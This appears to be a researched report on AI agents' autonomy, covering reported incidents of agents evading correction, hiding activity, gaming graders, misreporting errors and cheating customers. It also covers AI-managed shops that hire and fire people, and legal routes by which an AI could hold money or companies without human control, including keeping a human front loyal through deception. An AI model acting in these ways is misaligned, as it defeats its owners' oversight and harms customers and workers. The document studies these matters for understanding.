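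According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using the message board but decided the test didn't need to stop. A month earlier, an internal team had seen an agent on the board and others on the internet without permission. One major reason the agents escaped correction in this case was that people who could have intervened didn't think they needed to.

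SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes another case besides the message board. In September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a German wiki for software developers that had seen about 20 edits in the previous ten years. OpenAI had known about the episode but had not made it public. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company called it misalignment, similar to cases it had already shared, and promised a framework for reporting such incidents. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune that the framework would be voluntary and that existing American transparency laws would not cover these events.

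Besides OpenAI, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has also recorded such cases. Its catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 episodes in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and hid something about what it was doing. Nobody knows how many ordinary jobs agents completed without incident, so we can't calculate a rate from the catalogue. It does show that agents also misbehave outside tests set in invented companies.

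Milder versions of the same problem appear in everyday use. In late November 2026, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user meant, and that it often expands tasks beyond what the user asked for. This is one user's impression, but it is consistent with the laboratory results.

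### How long a task an agent can finish

The usual measure of persistence is METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to do more than a hundred tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. In March 2025, the best model had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes.

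Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives more recent values from METR's data file, as it stood in October 2026:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)** | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| **GPT-5.2 (December 2025)** | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| **Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026)** | 12 hours | 70 minutes |

The estimates are rough, with a plausible range for Claude Opus 4.6 of about 5 to 61 hours. Still, between the two Claude models, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon rose by less than half. Agents seem to be improving faster at occasionally finishing long jobs than at finishing jobs dependably.

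These figures are already behind the best models. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still carries that warning. METR's latest update, published on 20 November, is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title includes the claim that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

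The time horizon measures how hard a task is by the number of hours it takes a person. People often misread it as the time an agent can run by itself, but agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. OpenAI reported, for example, that GPT-6 Astra needed roughly 40 minutes per task on a test of operating a computer. A horizon of 12 hours is evidence that an agent can complete a long series of dependent steps, but it is little evidence of whether the agent could pursue a goal for six months.

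METR's tasks are also tidier than real work, with clear instructions and answers that software can check. Success rates on actual jobs are lower, though also rising quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finished its researchers' tasks without help. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. It was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

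Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave models the jobs its own staff do and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached about 82% while GPT-6.2 Astra stayed at 65%, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the six models Hong tested met the standard for an employee.

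One failure from the October round is especially relevant to how well AI agents persist through long tasks. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a major finding about what the models could do. Agents get through long tasks by noticing when they have failed and trying again, but an agent that mistakes its own error for a discovery will base its next step on that error.

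If an AI agent gets each stage of a ten-stage plan right 80% of the time and notices none of its mistakes, the whole plan works about 11% of the time (0.8^10). If it notices and repairs half of its mistakes, each stage succeeds 90% of the time and the plan works about 35% of the time. Success on long projects therefore depends heavily on catching errors, and at present a person usually does that.

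In tests, AI agents also match professionals on a small but rapidly growing share of freelance projects. For the Remote Labor Index, human judges compare an agent's work on projects such as architectural drawings and animations with the work of paid professionals, and the agent passes if its version is at least as good. The best agent passed on 2.5% of projects when the index began. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 passed on 15.8%.

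### Running a shop

Running a business is a better test of persistence than doing a single task, because a business has no natural end and small mistakes lead to unpaid bills later. In February 2025, Andon Labs released Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business. An agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, and has to order stock, set prices and keep the machine full for months of simulated time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with about $2,200 on average, while the one person who tried it ended with $844.

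Every model had some runs that collapsed, which the average does not show. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated its business as closed, and when the daily fee was still charged, it tried to report this to the FBI as a crime. Andon Labs gave the agents a notepad and searchable storage, and the collapses did not coincide with a model's memory filling up, so more storage alone would not have prevented them. A collapse typically began when the agent misread something small, such as treating an order as delivered while it was still on its way, and never recovered.

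A year later the collapses were much rarer. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 on a harder version of the test that covers a full simulated year, partly by promising customers refunds that it never paid. In a version with rival vending machines, it arranged with the others to keep prices up. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. The goal came from the owner's prompt, but the agent pursued it for a simulated year and chose dishonest methods that nobody had listed.

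Real customers were harder for an AI agent to handle than simulated ones. In Project Vend, an experiment in spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, gave discounts to nearly anyone who asked, and lost money overall. On the night of 31 March it began insisting that it was a person and would deliver orders in a blue blazer.

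In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models mostly ran the business at a profit. Anthropic gave part of the credit to routine procedures, such as making the agent look up costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. Staff could still talk the agent into bad deals. An agent that can be persuaded to give up a profit would presumably also have trouble holding on to a plan that everybody around it wanted to stop.

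### Notes, restarts and teams

The simplest way for the surrounding program to give an agent memory is to feed the whole record of the job back to the model each round. But a model can take in only so much text at once, and the record of a long job exceeds that limit. Many agents then use compaction, in which the model summarizes the older material and the program replaces that material with the summary. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 scored better on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar puzzles, when compaction was on and the model's earlier reasoning was kept.

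Summaries leave out details. Suppose an agent spends three months renegotiating a firm's insurance, and its owner wrote in the first week that it must not cancel the old policy until the new one starts. If the fourth summary omits that instruction, the agent will keep working just as diligently without it. It will still be pursuing a goal, but perhaps not quite the one its owner set, even though no one intended the change.

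An agent can keep notes in a file on what it has done and what comes next. After a crash or an upgrade, a fresh copy or a different model can read the file and continue. The goal is then stored in the file at least as much as in the model. This makes long projects possible but also easy to redirect, since anyone who can edit the file can change what the agent does next. Either the owner or an intruder can read the notes and delete them.

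The message board in the OpenAI case shows that notes can greatly extend persistence without anybody planning it. During training, some agents left notes on shared systems as a form of external memory. Agents that found these notes sometimes inferred that others were present and began using the same place to trade answers. OpenAI found that such unauthorised messages did not become more common over one training run, but the serious ones, in which agents passed each other data they shouldn't have, rose sharply. By July the board had been in use for weeks, so information remained available to the group for much longer than any one agent ran.

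Yet the group did not have to remember its goal, because OpenAI gave that goal to each new agent it started on the test. The group also lost its continuity once its owner acted. In the first hours of 20 July, staff closed the 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July OpenAI had reported the whole family of models shut down, but it then found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July. OpenAI had overlooked one of its own models for six days, and a system determined to survive could exploit such poor record-keeping, though nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that this one was trying to.

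Agents working in a team also spread mistakes to one another. OpenAI lists messages from other agents among the causes of the incident, because they drew some agents away from their tasks. An agent that trusts a message from an unknown sender can pick up a useful answer, a false one, or a new goal. Agents would need a way to tell these apart to sustain a conspiracy, and an owner would need one to run a company with them.

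### What has been shown so far

AI agents will use means their owners never approved to reach goals their owners set, and the Hugging Face case established this outside the laboratory. The o3 experiment showed something closer to a goal that no owner set, because the model's interest in pleasing the grader came from training and would carry over to its next task. That interest is still far from a desire to govern people.

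The evidence for other properties is partial. Models have resisted replacement, but mainly in staged scenarios that gave them few other options. They have concealed things, mostly from automated graders, and often while explaining the plan in plain words. They can work through a task that would take a person a full working day, though they finish perhaps half the time. In simulations, they have stayed on a task for a simulated year. Groups of models have shared a memory for weeks while working on a project that their owner kept restarting.

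Nobody in this work has demonstrated an agent that forms a long-term project unasked, keeps it after a job ends and resumes it after its owner has cut it off. None of these agents tried to gain lasting power over people, let alone put them to work. The most worrying observation would be an agent that returned to the same unrequested project when given a new job with no notes from the old one, which would be fairly easy to recognise.

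## AI systems that hire and manage people

AI agents have already hired people, set their shifts and, in one case, recommended dismissing a worker. The best-documented example is Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco that an agent called Luna has run since 1 April 2026. Andon Labs, the company behind the vending experiments, owns the shop and uses it to test whether an agent can manage people in addition to stock and money. The shop depends on AI-directed labour, meaning physical work that people do on an AI system's instructions.

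### Finding staff

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave the AI system Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). The lab told Luna to open a shop and make a profit. The rent comes to $270,000 over the three years. SFist (2026) reported that the lab's founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, didn't expect the business to be lucrative.

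Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours and commissioned a mural. It couldn't carry a box or unlock a door, so it needed staff. It advertised on the job site Indeed and held about 20 voice interviews of five to 15 minutes each. Some applicants got an offer after a single call. Luna turned down computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience.

Applicants did not always know that they were talking to software. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* quotes Luna's explanation that mentioning that it was an AI in the job listing would "likely deter good applicants". This is a mild case of an AI having an instrumental reason to hide something, since its owner wanted the shop staffed and saying less made hiring easier. Luna did tell the truth when the subject came up. When one applicant remarked that its camera was off, it replied that it was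 an AI and had no face. But an applicant who never asked could have accepted the job without knowing that an AI would be managing them.

### Running the shop from a distance

Luna manages the shop through email, a phone line, a messaging service and security cameras. After 13 days, it wrote a blog post, *On Running a Real Business*, describing how it divides decisions with Andon Labs. It ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards and changed employees' schedules without asking anyone. When a checkout tool broke, it asked "the Board", its name for the people at the lab, for help.

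Luna made scheduling mistakes. The day after the shop opened, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee asking for somebody to come in. Moneywise reports that it also arranged for a technician and a member of the lab's staff to be at the shop early on a Sunday, when the staff member wasn't due to work.

A manager that nobody can reach is a bigger problem than mistakes like these, which irritate employees but are easy to fix. Two visitors from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division, John Torous and Jill Noorily, tried to buy something in June while Luna was offline. Customers normally pay by picking up a telephone and talking to the agent. Unlike most shop assistants, the employee on duty couldn't take cash or a card, because nobody had given staff permission to. The visitors then spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna, and the mugs they had bought arrived broken.

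According to Success, Luna also used the cameras to watch its staff, and updated the employee handbook after seeing an employee looking at a phone during a quiet hour. Success also reports that Luna set women's pay $2 an hour below that of a man it had hired. With so few employees, the gap isn't enough to show that the model is biased against women, but it could still be unlawful, and the employer would be legally responsible.

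### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs runs a similar experiment in Sweden, where an agent called Mona handles purchasing, administration and staff at Andon Café. Fortune (2026) reported that when the café needed a barista, the agent posted job ads, read applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers without help.

The staff soon found gaps in their manager's knowledge of the kitchen. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, according to the lab's account, quoted in Willison (2026). When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested using a high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, Mona ordered 22.5 kg of tinned ones for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its stranger purchases on a shelf where customers could see them and called it the "Hall of Shame", which suggests they probably didn't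 fear their manager.

Both agents, Luna and Mona, were lenient about attendance. They approved all 26 requests for time off and gave no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals, according to TechFeed's summary of an article in The Decoder. LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026), a newsletter written in the voice of an AI agent and not a strong source, adds that seven of those requests came with less than 48 hours' notice and left the shop closed. It also says the agents paid above the market rate and raised their offers when people asked.

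A manager can be generous with staff and still fail to look after them. One employee asked to work every day in May to save for a car, and Luna agreed. California restricts seven-day working weeks and can require extra pay for them, so agreeing exposed the lab to a legal claim. A human manager with some experience would probably have looked up the rule, or at least known it existed.

### Late for 17 of 23 shifts

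Luna had written the rule that led to the dismissal. After the lab asked whether the shop had any basic workplace rules, Luna produced a full employee handbook. According to Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?*, its attendance policy allowed a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, and shorter hours or dismissal for further lateness.

One employee then came in late for 17 of 23 shifts. One Sunday, when working alone, the employee opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna formally recorded six of the late arrivals and let the other 11 pass. Once, when the employee promised to arrive at 10:45, Luna replied that it was no problem and there was no need to hurry, and the employee clocked in at 11:08. The policy counted only unexcused lateness, so a manager that excused every late arrival would never have had to apply it.

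Luna had also lost track of the policy. The handbook was still in its stored files, but the model was no longer using it. Agents lose their owners' instructions in the same way, though in this case the rule was Luna's own and an employee benefited.

The lab's staff eventually stepped in, and events went as follows:

1. They told Luna to search its memory for the handbook. It found the policy and proposed a documented verbal warning, because it had no record of any earlier formal step.
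2. They told it that formal conversations with the employee had already taken place offline. They also complained that something seemed to go wrong on every shift, and asked it to consider whether this was "really the right fit".
3. Luna went through the full record, which also included private purchases on the company card and ignored instructions. It recommended parting ways. As an alternative it offered a final written warning and a two-week improvement plan.
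4. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal. Luna had advised that it should happen in a conversation, which meant that a person had to do it.

Petersson admitted to Time that asking about the right fit was "a leading question", according to The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US*. Before Luna recommended the dismissal, the lab's staff had given it the evidence, asked the question and strongly hinted at the answer. Luna's owner already appeared to favour the dismissal, so it is misleading to say that an AI fired someone, although the lab itself announced the event in those words.

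The dismissal took place in July, and Andon Labs published its account on 14 August under the title "AI bosses are slow to fire and quick to hire". Some news reports said that Luna had issued warnings for months, but Luna wrote in the logs that no formal step was on file. Reports also disagree about which model Luna was running when it made the recommendation. The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Luna used when the shop opened, while the lab's announcement names Claude Opus 4.8. Luna is the name of the shop's agent, whichever model it runs on, so the staff kept the same manager in name while the lab replaced the model that made most of the decisions.

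Profile's *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека* points out that automated systems had already dismissed temporary workers. This case was new because a language model acted as the manager, discussing a particular employee's record and giving reasons.

### How other models handled the same decisions

Andon Labs then replayed the case with seven models, three times each. Four recommended dismissal every time, and GPT-5.6 Terra never did. The lab concluded that most leading models would have done what Luna did and that weaker ones would have hesitated more. It later tested GPT-4o, an older model with a reputation for flattering users, which recommended dismissal in 20% of runs.

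Three runs are too few to show that GPT-5.6 Terra is any more reluctant to recommend dismissal than GPT-4o. A model that recommended dismissal one time in five would still refuse three times in a row about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). Similarly, a model that recommended it four times in five would have about an even chance of doing so in all three runs. The replays are better evidence that models often recommend dismissal than that they do so steadily more often as they improve.

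They also don't test whether a model would notice a pattern without being told, the part of a manager's job at which Luna had failed. Somebody had already identified each case as a problem before a model received it. An agent that gives sound answers when asked may still let a problem run for months if the owner doesn't ask.

Hiring a replacement exposed a similar weakness. One applicant had changed jobs many times, and there were other reasons for caution. In all 21 replays, the models still recommended hiring the applicant and counted the many short jobs as broad experience. When the lab reminded them what had gone wrong with the previous employee, the models recommended checking references first in 18 of the 21 replays. In the real shop, Luna couldn't reach any of the applicant's references, but it gave the applicant a paid trial shift anyway and again recommended hiring. The models did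 the same in 17 of the 21 replays. The applicant missed out only because Andon Labs insisted on at least one working reference.

The models were ready to dismiss one person after a prompt and to hire another with almost no prompting. A tendency to agree with whoever is making the request explains both better than a simple preference for being kind to workers, which doesn't explain both. The employee wanted to be excused, the applicant wanted a job, and the lab's staff seemed to want a dismissal. But the experiment wasn't designed to separate these explanations, and a model may just give too much weight to whatever it has read most recently.

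### Would a better agent be a harsher boss?

Petersson told Business Insider that the experiment had not shown that AI managers are more ruthless than people, and that a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner. But The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes him warning that developers increasingly train models "to be more ruthless and follow goals", and that people may not want to live in a future where such models can fire them.

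The warning has some merit. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated customers for profit in the vending simulation, and an agent that does that might also exploit its staff. Luna could be abrupt when the shop's operation was at risk. When the employee who was about to lose the job messaged during a shift to say they were heading out, Luna began its reply with "STOP" and told them to turn round at once. It then checked the front-door camera, saw an empty shop with the door open, and recorded this as a further reason for ending their employment. A human manager might well have replied as sharply, but probably wouldn't have collected and filed the evidence within minutes.

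However, Luna was still not strict about attendance after it switched to a stronger model, Claude Fable 5. In July, after the dismissal, an employee said they would be half an hour late and then opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna told the employee not to stress and logged the episode as "no issue".

How harshly an AI manager treats staff may depend more on which model the owner picks and what the owner tells it to do than on how capable it is. According to LobsterBlog, GLM 5.2 sided with employees in 63% of the lab's tests of conflicts between staff and business, while GPT-5.6 Sol sided with the business in 74%. If those figures are right, an owner who found one AI manager too soft could replace it with a harsher one overnight, without persuading anyone. This is slower and more awkward with human managers, since some refuse to do unpleasant things to their staff, and the staff may know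 it.

### Who was really in charge

All the shop's workers are formally employees of Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay and gives them full legal protection. A monitoring program compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the lab when Luna breaks a rule. The lab's staff can intervene by sending Luna a message, and Petersson has said they would do so if it made an illegal or unethical decision. The lab set Luna's goal, provided the money and held the lease. Luna was directing the lab's employees on the lab's behalf and had no independent power over them.

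Logs that Time later saw show that Luna needed regular direction from a member of the lab's staff, although its blog post had denied that a team of engineers was "pulling levers behind a curtain". A model's description of its own independence is weak evidence in any case, because its training text includes a lot of confident writing by managers, which it may imitate, and because it can't see everything its owner does.

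The owner didn't get the profit it had asked for, either. The shop's balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, and Petersson partly blamed Luna's management. Luna let staff close the shop at short notice, which doesn't help make a profit. But Luna gained nothing from this policy, and the lab could have changed it with a single message. An agent can depart from its owner's goal through carelessness or eagerness to please, without having a rival goal.

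The workers had mixed feelings. One told Pirate Wires (*the first human fired by ai*, 2026) that it was the easiest job they had ever had and called their boss "a damn near non-entity". This employee was more worried that Luna couldn't run the shop at a profit. Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that staff found working for an AI manager "nauseating and disgusting". Felix Carson, one of Luna's first hires, told Time that he found it disgusting but was there because he needed a job.

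That last remark describes someone with poor alternatives to his job. Carson stayed in the shop because he needed an income. Luna hadn't caused that need and could make it worse only by recommending his dismissal, which people at the lab would have had to approve. An ordinary company might not review such recommendations so carefully, particularly if it had bought the agent to save on managers. An owner who wants to get rid of somebody can also ask the agent a leading question, get the expected answer and present the decision as the software's.

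Petersson expects many more people to work under such arrangements. He thinks AI systems will be able to create a lot of value but will be "bottlenecked by physical labour", according to NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*. Andon Market fits that forecast in one respect, since Luna hired people for the work it couldn't do itself. But the store was an experiment that its founders never expected to pay for itself, so it can't show that companies will find it worthwhile to put agents in charge.

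### A company of agents and a market for errands

An owner can overrule an agent only if the owner knows what it is doing. The journalist Evan Ratliff ran into this problem at HurumoAI, a start-up he cofounded in 2025 and staffed with five AI agents. It later took on one human intern. In an article excerpted in Briefly's *All of My Employees Are AI Agents, and So Are My Executives*, Ratliff describes a call from Ash, the agent acting as chief technology officer, while the company was trying to get its product into testing. Judging by the call, the agents had been talking without his knowledge and deciding to do things he hadn't asked for.

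Ratliff was partly responsible, because he had let the agents contact one another freely and could have withdrawn that ability. The situation would be harder on an employee who takes instructions from the agents. An intern who gets an instruction from Ash can't easily tell whether it came from Ratliff, from another agent or from no one, and may do a day's work that nobody wanted. In a larger company, the owner might hear about the problem only when the employee complained.

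RentAHuman, a website that the software engineer Alexander Liteplo launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for single tasks rather than lasting jobs. People list their skills, location and hourly rate. An agent connects through a software interface and either searches the listings or posts a task with a price. The person it chooses does the task, sends proof such as a photograph, and receives payment through the site. An agent can hire people this way without a shop, a rota or a staff handbook, as long as its owner has given it money to spend.

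Within weeks the site's own counter showed hundreds of thousands of registered people, but there were few tasks for them. Reece Rogers, a reporter for Wired who offered his services that month, earned nothing. Several of the tasks he came across were publicity for AI companies. One task, posted by an agent, was to deliver flowers to Anthropic, which turned out to be a promotion for a start-up. When Rogers didn't deliver them, the agent sent him repeated messages, but it could withhold only the fee.

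## Whether an AI system can own money and make contracts

If Reece Rogers had delivered the flowers and the agent hadn't paid him, he couldn't have sued it. No legal system recognises an AI agent as a person, as a lawyer who signed up for RentAHuman points out in JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*. The agent is property and can't own money, owe a debt or go to court. Any contract made through its messages binds a person or company instead.

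An AI system can still spend money, but access to money is much easier to lose than ownership. Luna had $100,000 and a company card, and Andon Labs could have cancelled the card at any time. An owner whose money disappears can ask a court to get it back, which is partly why landlords, banks and employees are willing to deal with owners. A system that sought lasting economic power over people would need something that works like ownership.

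A legal person is anything that can hold rights and duties in law, including a company, so an AI system would not have to prove that it has a mind to own money or make contracts. Hoel and Aguirre, in *The Rights Monster* (2026), trace this idea of a legal person to a 1250 commentary in which Pope Innocent IV described how monasteries could have certain rights without having souls. Most schemes for giving an AI system property therefore use a company as the legal owner.

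### When an AI agent hires someone

American law generally treats a program as a tool of whoever uses it and holds the user responsible for what it does, even when nobody foresaw it. Andon Labs, as the employer, therefore couldn't avoid a legal claim over the seven-day work weeks at Andon Market by pointing out that Luna had agreed to them.

The word "agent" is misleading here. In law, an agent is a person with authority to act for somebody else, called the principal. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) applies this law to AI, along with the economic theory of what goes wrong when people delegate work. The fit is imperfect because a human agent who exceeds his instructions may have to pay for it himself, while an AI agent has nothing to pay with, so the worker has to find a principal who can pay.

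On RentAHuman, that may be difficult. A JURIST article lists three candidates: the developer who built the agent, the company that owns the account, and the platform. The company that owns the account seems the natural choice, but a worker who has dealt only with software may not know its name, and few people would hire a lawyer over the fee for one errand.

It is also unclear whether such workers are employees, with a right to the minimum wage. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court gave Uber drivers that right, largely because Uber controlled their routes, fares and access to the app. An appeals court in Amsterdam reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers in January 2026. An article in JURIST argues that the more exactly an algorithm specifies a task, the stronger the case that the person doing it is an employee. That is reasonable for someone an agent directs all day, but less so for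 someone who accepts one errand and can ignore the next.

Responsibility for crimes is harder to assign. An agent told to find out everything about a woman's daily routine could pay one worker to note when she leaves a building and another to photograph a parked car, and neither would know what the information was for. The person who gave the instruction could still be convicted of stalking if the police identified them. But an agent given a harmless instruction might come up with the unlawful errand by itself. Criminal guilt usually depends on what somebody intended, knew or recklessly ignored, so there may then be nobody to convict. The victim could still bring a civil claim, which would depend on whether the owner should have foreseen the harm. After the incidents of 2026, owners will find it harder to argue that they couldn't have expected an agent to break rules.

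### A company with no members

The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that software can already run an American company that no human owns. His method uses the limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, are not personally liable for its debts. A private contract called the operating agreement determines how the company makes decisions. Bayern, in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), sets out four steps:

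1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers the software, and any machines it needs, to the company.
4. The founder leaves.

The company would then own the property and make the contracts, and the software would control the company. The fourth step is the disputed one. Under the model statute that more than 20 states have adopted in some form, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern explains in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (2019) that this is only a default, which the operating agreement can change or remove. New York's default is 180 days, and its statute also lets the agreement set another period.

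The lawyer Matt Scherer replied that courts would not accept this. New York defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so he thinks a company that loses its last member stops being an LLC. Bayern answers that the definition does not apply where the context requires otherwise, and that the same statute plainly allows an LLC to have no members for some time. Bayern's reading seems to fit the wording better. But the legislators were probably thinking of a temporary gap after an owner's death, and a judge might take that into account.

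Bayern also describes two fallback methods in which the company still has members on paper. The founder can set up two LLCs, make each the only member of the other, and then leave both. Or the founder can pay 1,000 scattered strangers to become members, require 990 of them to agree to any change, and pay 20 of them to promise to vote no. At most 980 could then agree, so the software would continue without interference. Only one state would have to permit such a company, because other states normally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of its home state.

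LoPucki, in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), accepted Bayern's reading of the law but was horrified by it, writing that human survival may depend on rejecting its premises. That seems too strong, because the company would still be vulnerable. It would have to hire a lawyer whenever somebody sued, or lose by default. A state could dissolve it, a court could seize its assets, and a legislature could close the loophole. American banks also generally want the name of a real person who controls an account. But the founder's departure does remove the one person with a clear right to change the software's instructions, which matters more for machine control than the money does.

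A company could also reach the same condition gradually. JURIST describes a 1986 thought experiment by the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen, in which an ordinary firm replaces its workers with machines, hands its decisions to computers and finally buys back all its own shares. Control would pass from the owners to the machines through a series of lawful business decisions, and outsiders would hardly notice.

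### A human front

A simpler method is to have a person hold the property and sign the papers. In 2023 Charles Engdahl, a Minnesota man, registered an LLC for an AI system he called Charles Too, with himself as its "legal guardian". The press release *Charles Too Becomes First AI Entity With Its Own Legal Identity* (EIN Presswire, 2023) said the system could own property and make binding agreements. Legally, the company could do those things, but the software gained no rights.

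A person who acts as a front for an AI system could betray it. Bayern notes that a founder who remains the only member can normally rewrite the operating agreement and take the gains. A trustee, who holds property for somebody else's benefit, has stricter duties, but those duties offer little protection if the beneficiary can't enforce them in court. An AI system would have to keep its front loyal by paying, deceiving or threatening them. Deception may be the most practical, since someone who believed they were working for a reclusive investor would have no reason to betray an AI system.

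Delaware is considering a legal form that would give official status to a human who fronts for an AI system. In July, its secretary of state and the head of Norm AI, a company that encodes regulations in software, announced the "artificial intelligence company" in Fortune (2026). They argued that a legal identity would give courts a defined entity to hold responsible and order to pay damages. The legislature has not yet taken up the proposal and will return in January 2027, according to Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026).

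Under the Delaware General Assembly's draft, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), an AI agent would manage a company that could own property and pursue any lawful business except banking. The company would need exactly one member, either a person or an ordinary Delaware business. The member could dissolve the company at will, and only the member could sue in its name. A company that lost its member would have to wind up. One such company couldn't be the member of another, so two of them couldn't own each other. An ordinary LLC could be the member, so somebody might still use one of Bayern's companies as the member, though the draft also provides for a human representative.

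The draft therefore benefits owners much more than machines. The member would generally not have to pay for what the company did if the company had enough capital. The exceptions are fraud and cases where the member knew, or should have known, that it was using the company to break the law or letting it act outside its stated purpose. James Comer, chair of the House Oversight Committee, objected that the plan could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts, according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. The secretary of state denies that this is the aim. "We're trying to define where exactly liability lands," she said, quoted in WHYY's *Legal experts question who's liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea*.

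The company may protect its owner from liability less than either side assumes. Suppose a worker wins $300,000 from an AI company that has $100,000, leaving it short of capital. The draft obliges the member to top up the capital whenever necessary, and lets creditors enforce this. Read literally, it would let the worker pursue the member for the rest, although another clause makes the company's debts its own rather than the member's. Jenkins (2026) reports that the law professor Ann Lipton also doubts that the company would give owners the protection they want. The trial rules allow the company to test its business only with "counterparties", a term that excludes individuals, and leave it unclear whether hiring a person would count as testing.

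### Wallets held by agents

Cryptocurrency seems to remove the need for a human front. A wallet is essentially a secret number, called the private key, and whoever has the key can move the money. Software can generate a key in a fraction of a second without an identity check.

In the documented cases, the AI systems are less independent than they sound. In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot whose posts he had enjoyed, but its creator, Andy Ayrey, managed the wallet. In 2026 the makers of an agent called Manfred went further. Claw Times, which mostly repeats their statements, reports that Manfred can trade more than 30 cryptocurrencies and convert them into ordinary money in an account, and that it has an LLC that "belongs to the agent". Claw Times doesn't give the account's balance. An LLC can't belong to something that the law doesn't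 recognise as an owner, so either a person owns this one or the arrangement depends on an argument like Bayern's.

An AI agent that holds the key to a wallet possesses the money without owning it. Whoever runs the agent's server can read any key that the agent's program can read, and can copy it and empty the wallet. The agent would have no legal claim against that person. It could try to hide the key from its owner, but it would still need somebody to run its server.

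An agent also has trouble spending the money on labour. RentAHuman pays its workers through ordinary cards and bank transfers, and exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into dollars usually check the customer's identity. Some workers would accept cryptocurrency directly. A program could hold the fee and release it automatically once the work is done, which would replace part of what a contract does. This works well when software can verify the result, such as a file or another payment, but badly for a job like watering a tree, where the proof is a photograph.

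### States that rule out AI personhood

While Delaware considers companies run by AI, other states have passed or proposed laws declaring that AI systems can never be persons. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counted at least nine such states in June and objected that the laws settle the question permanently while research continues.

| State | Latest known status |
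|---|---|
| **Idaho** | Law since 2022 |
| **North Dakota** | Law since 2023 |
| **Utah** | Law since 2024 |
| **Tennessee** | Both houses passed a bill in April 2026, and the governor reportedly signed it |
| **Oklahoma** | The House passed a bill by 94 to 2 in March 2026 |
| **Ohio, Missouri, South Carolina, Washington** | Bills pending in June 2026 |

The Regulatory Review still listed Tennessee's bill as pending in June, but AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) includes it among the measures signed in April. In November, Hoel and Aguirre counted at least four states with a ban on AI personhood, which is consistent with the bill having been signed. Some of these laws cover more than AI. Utah's, for example, also denies personhood to weather and plants, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*.

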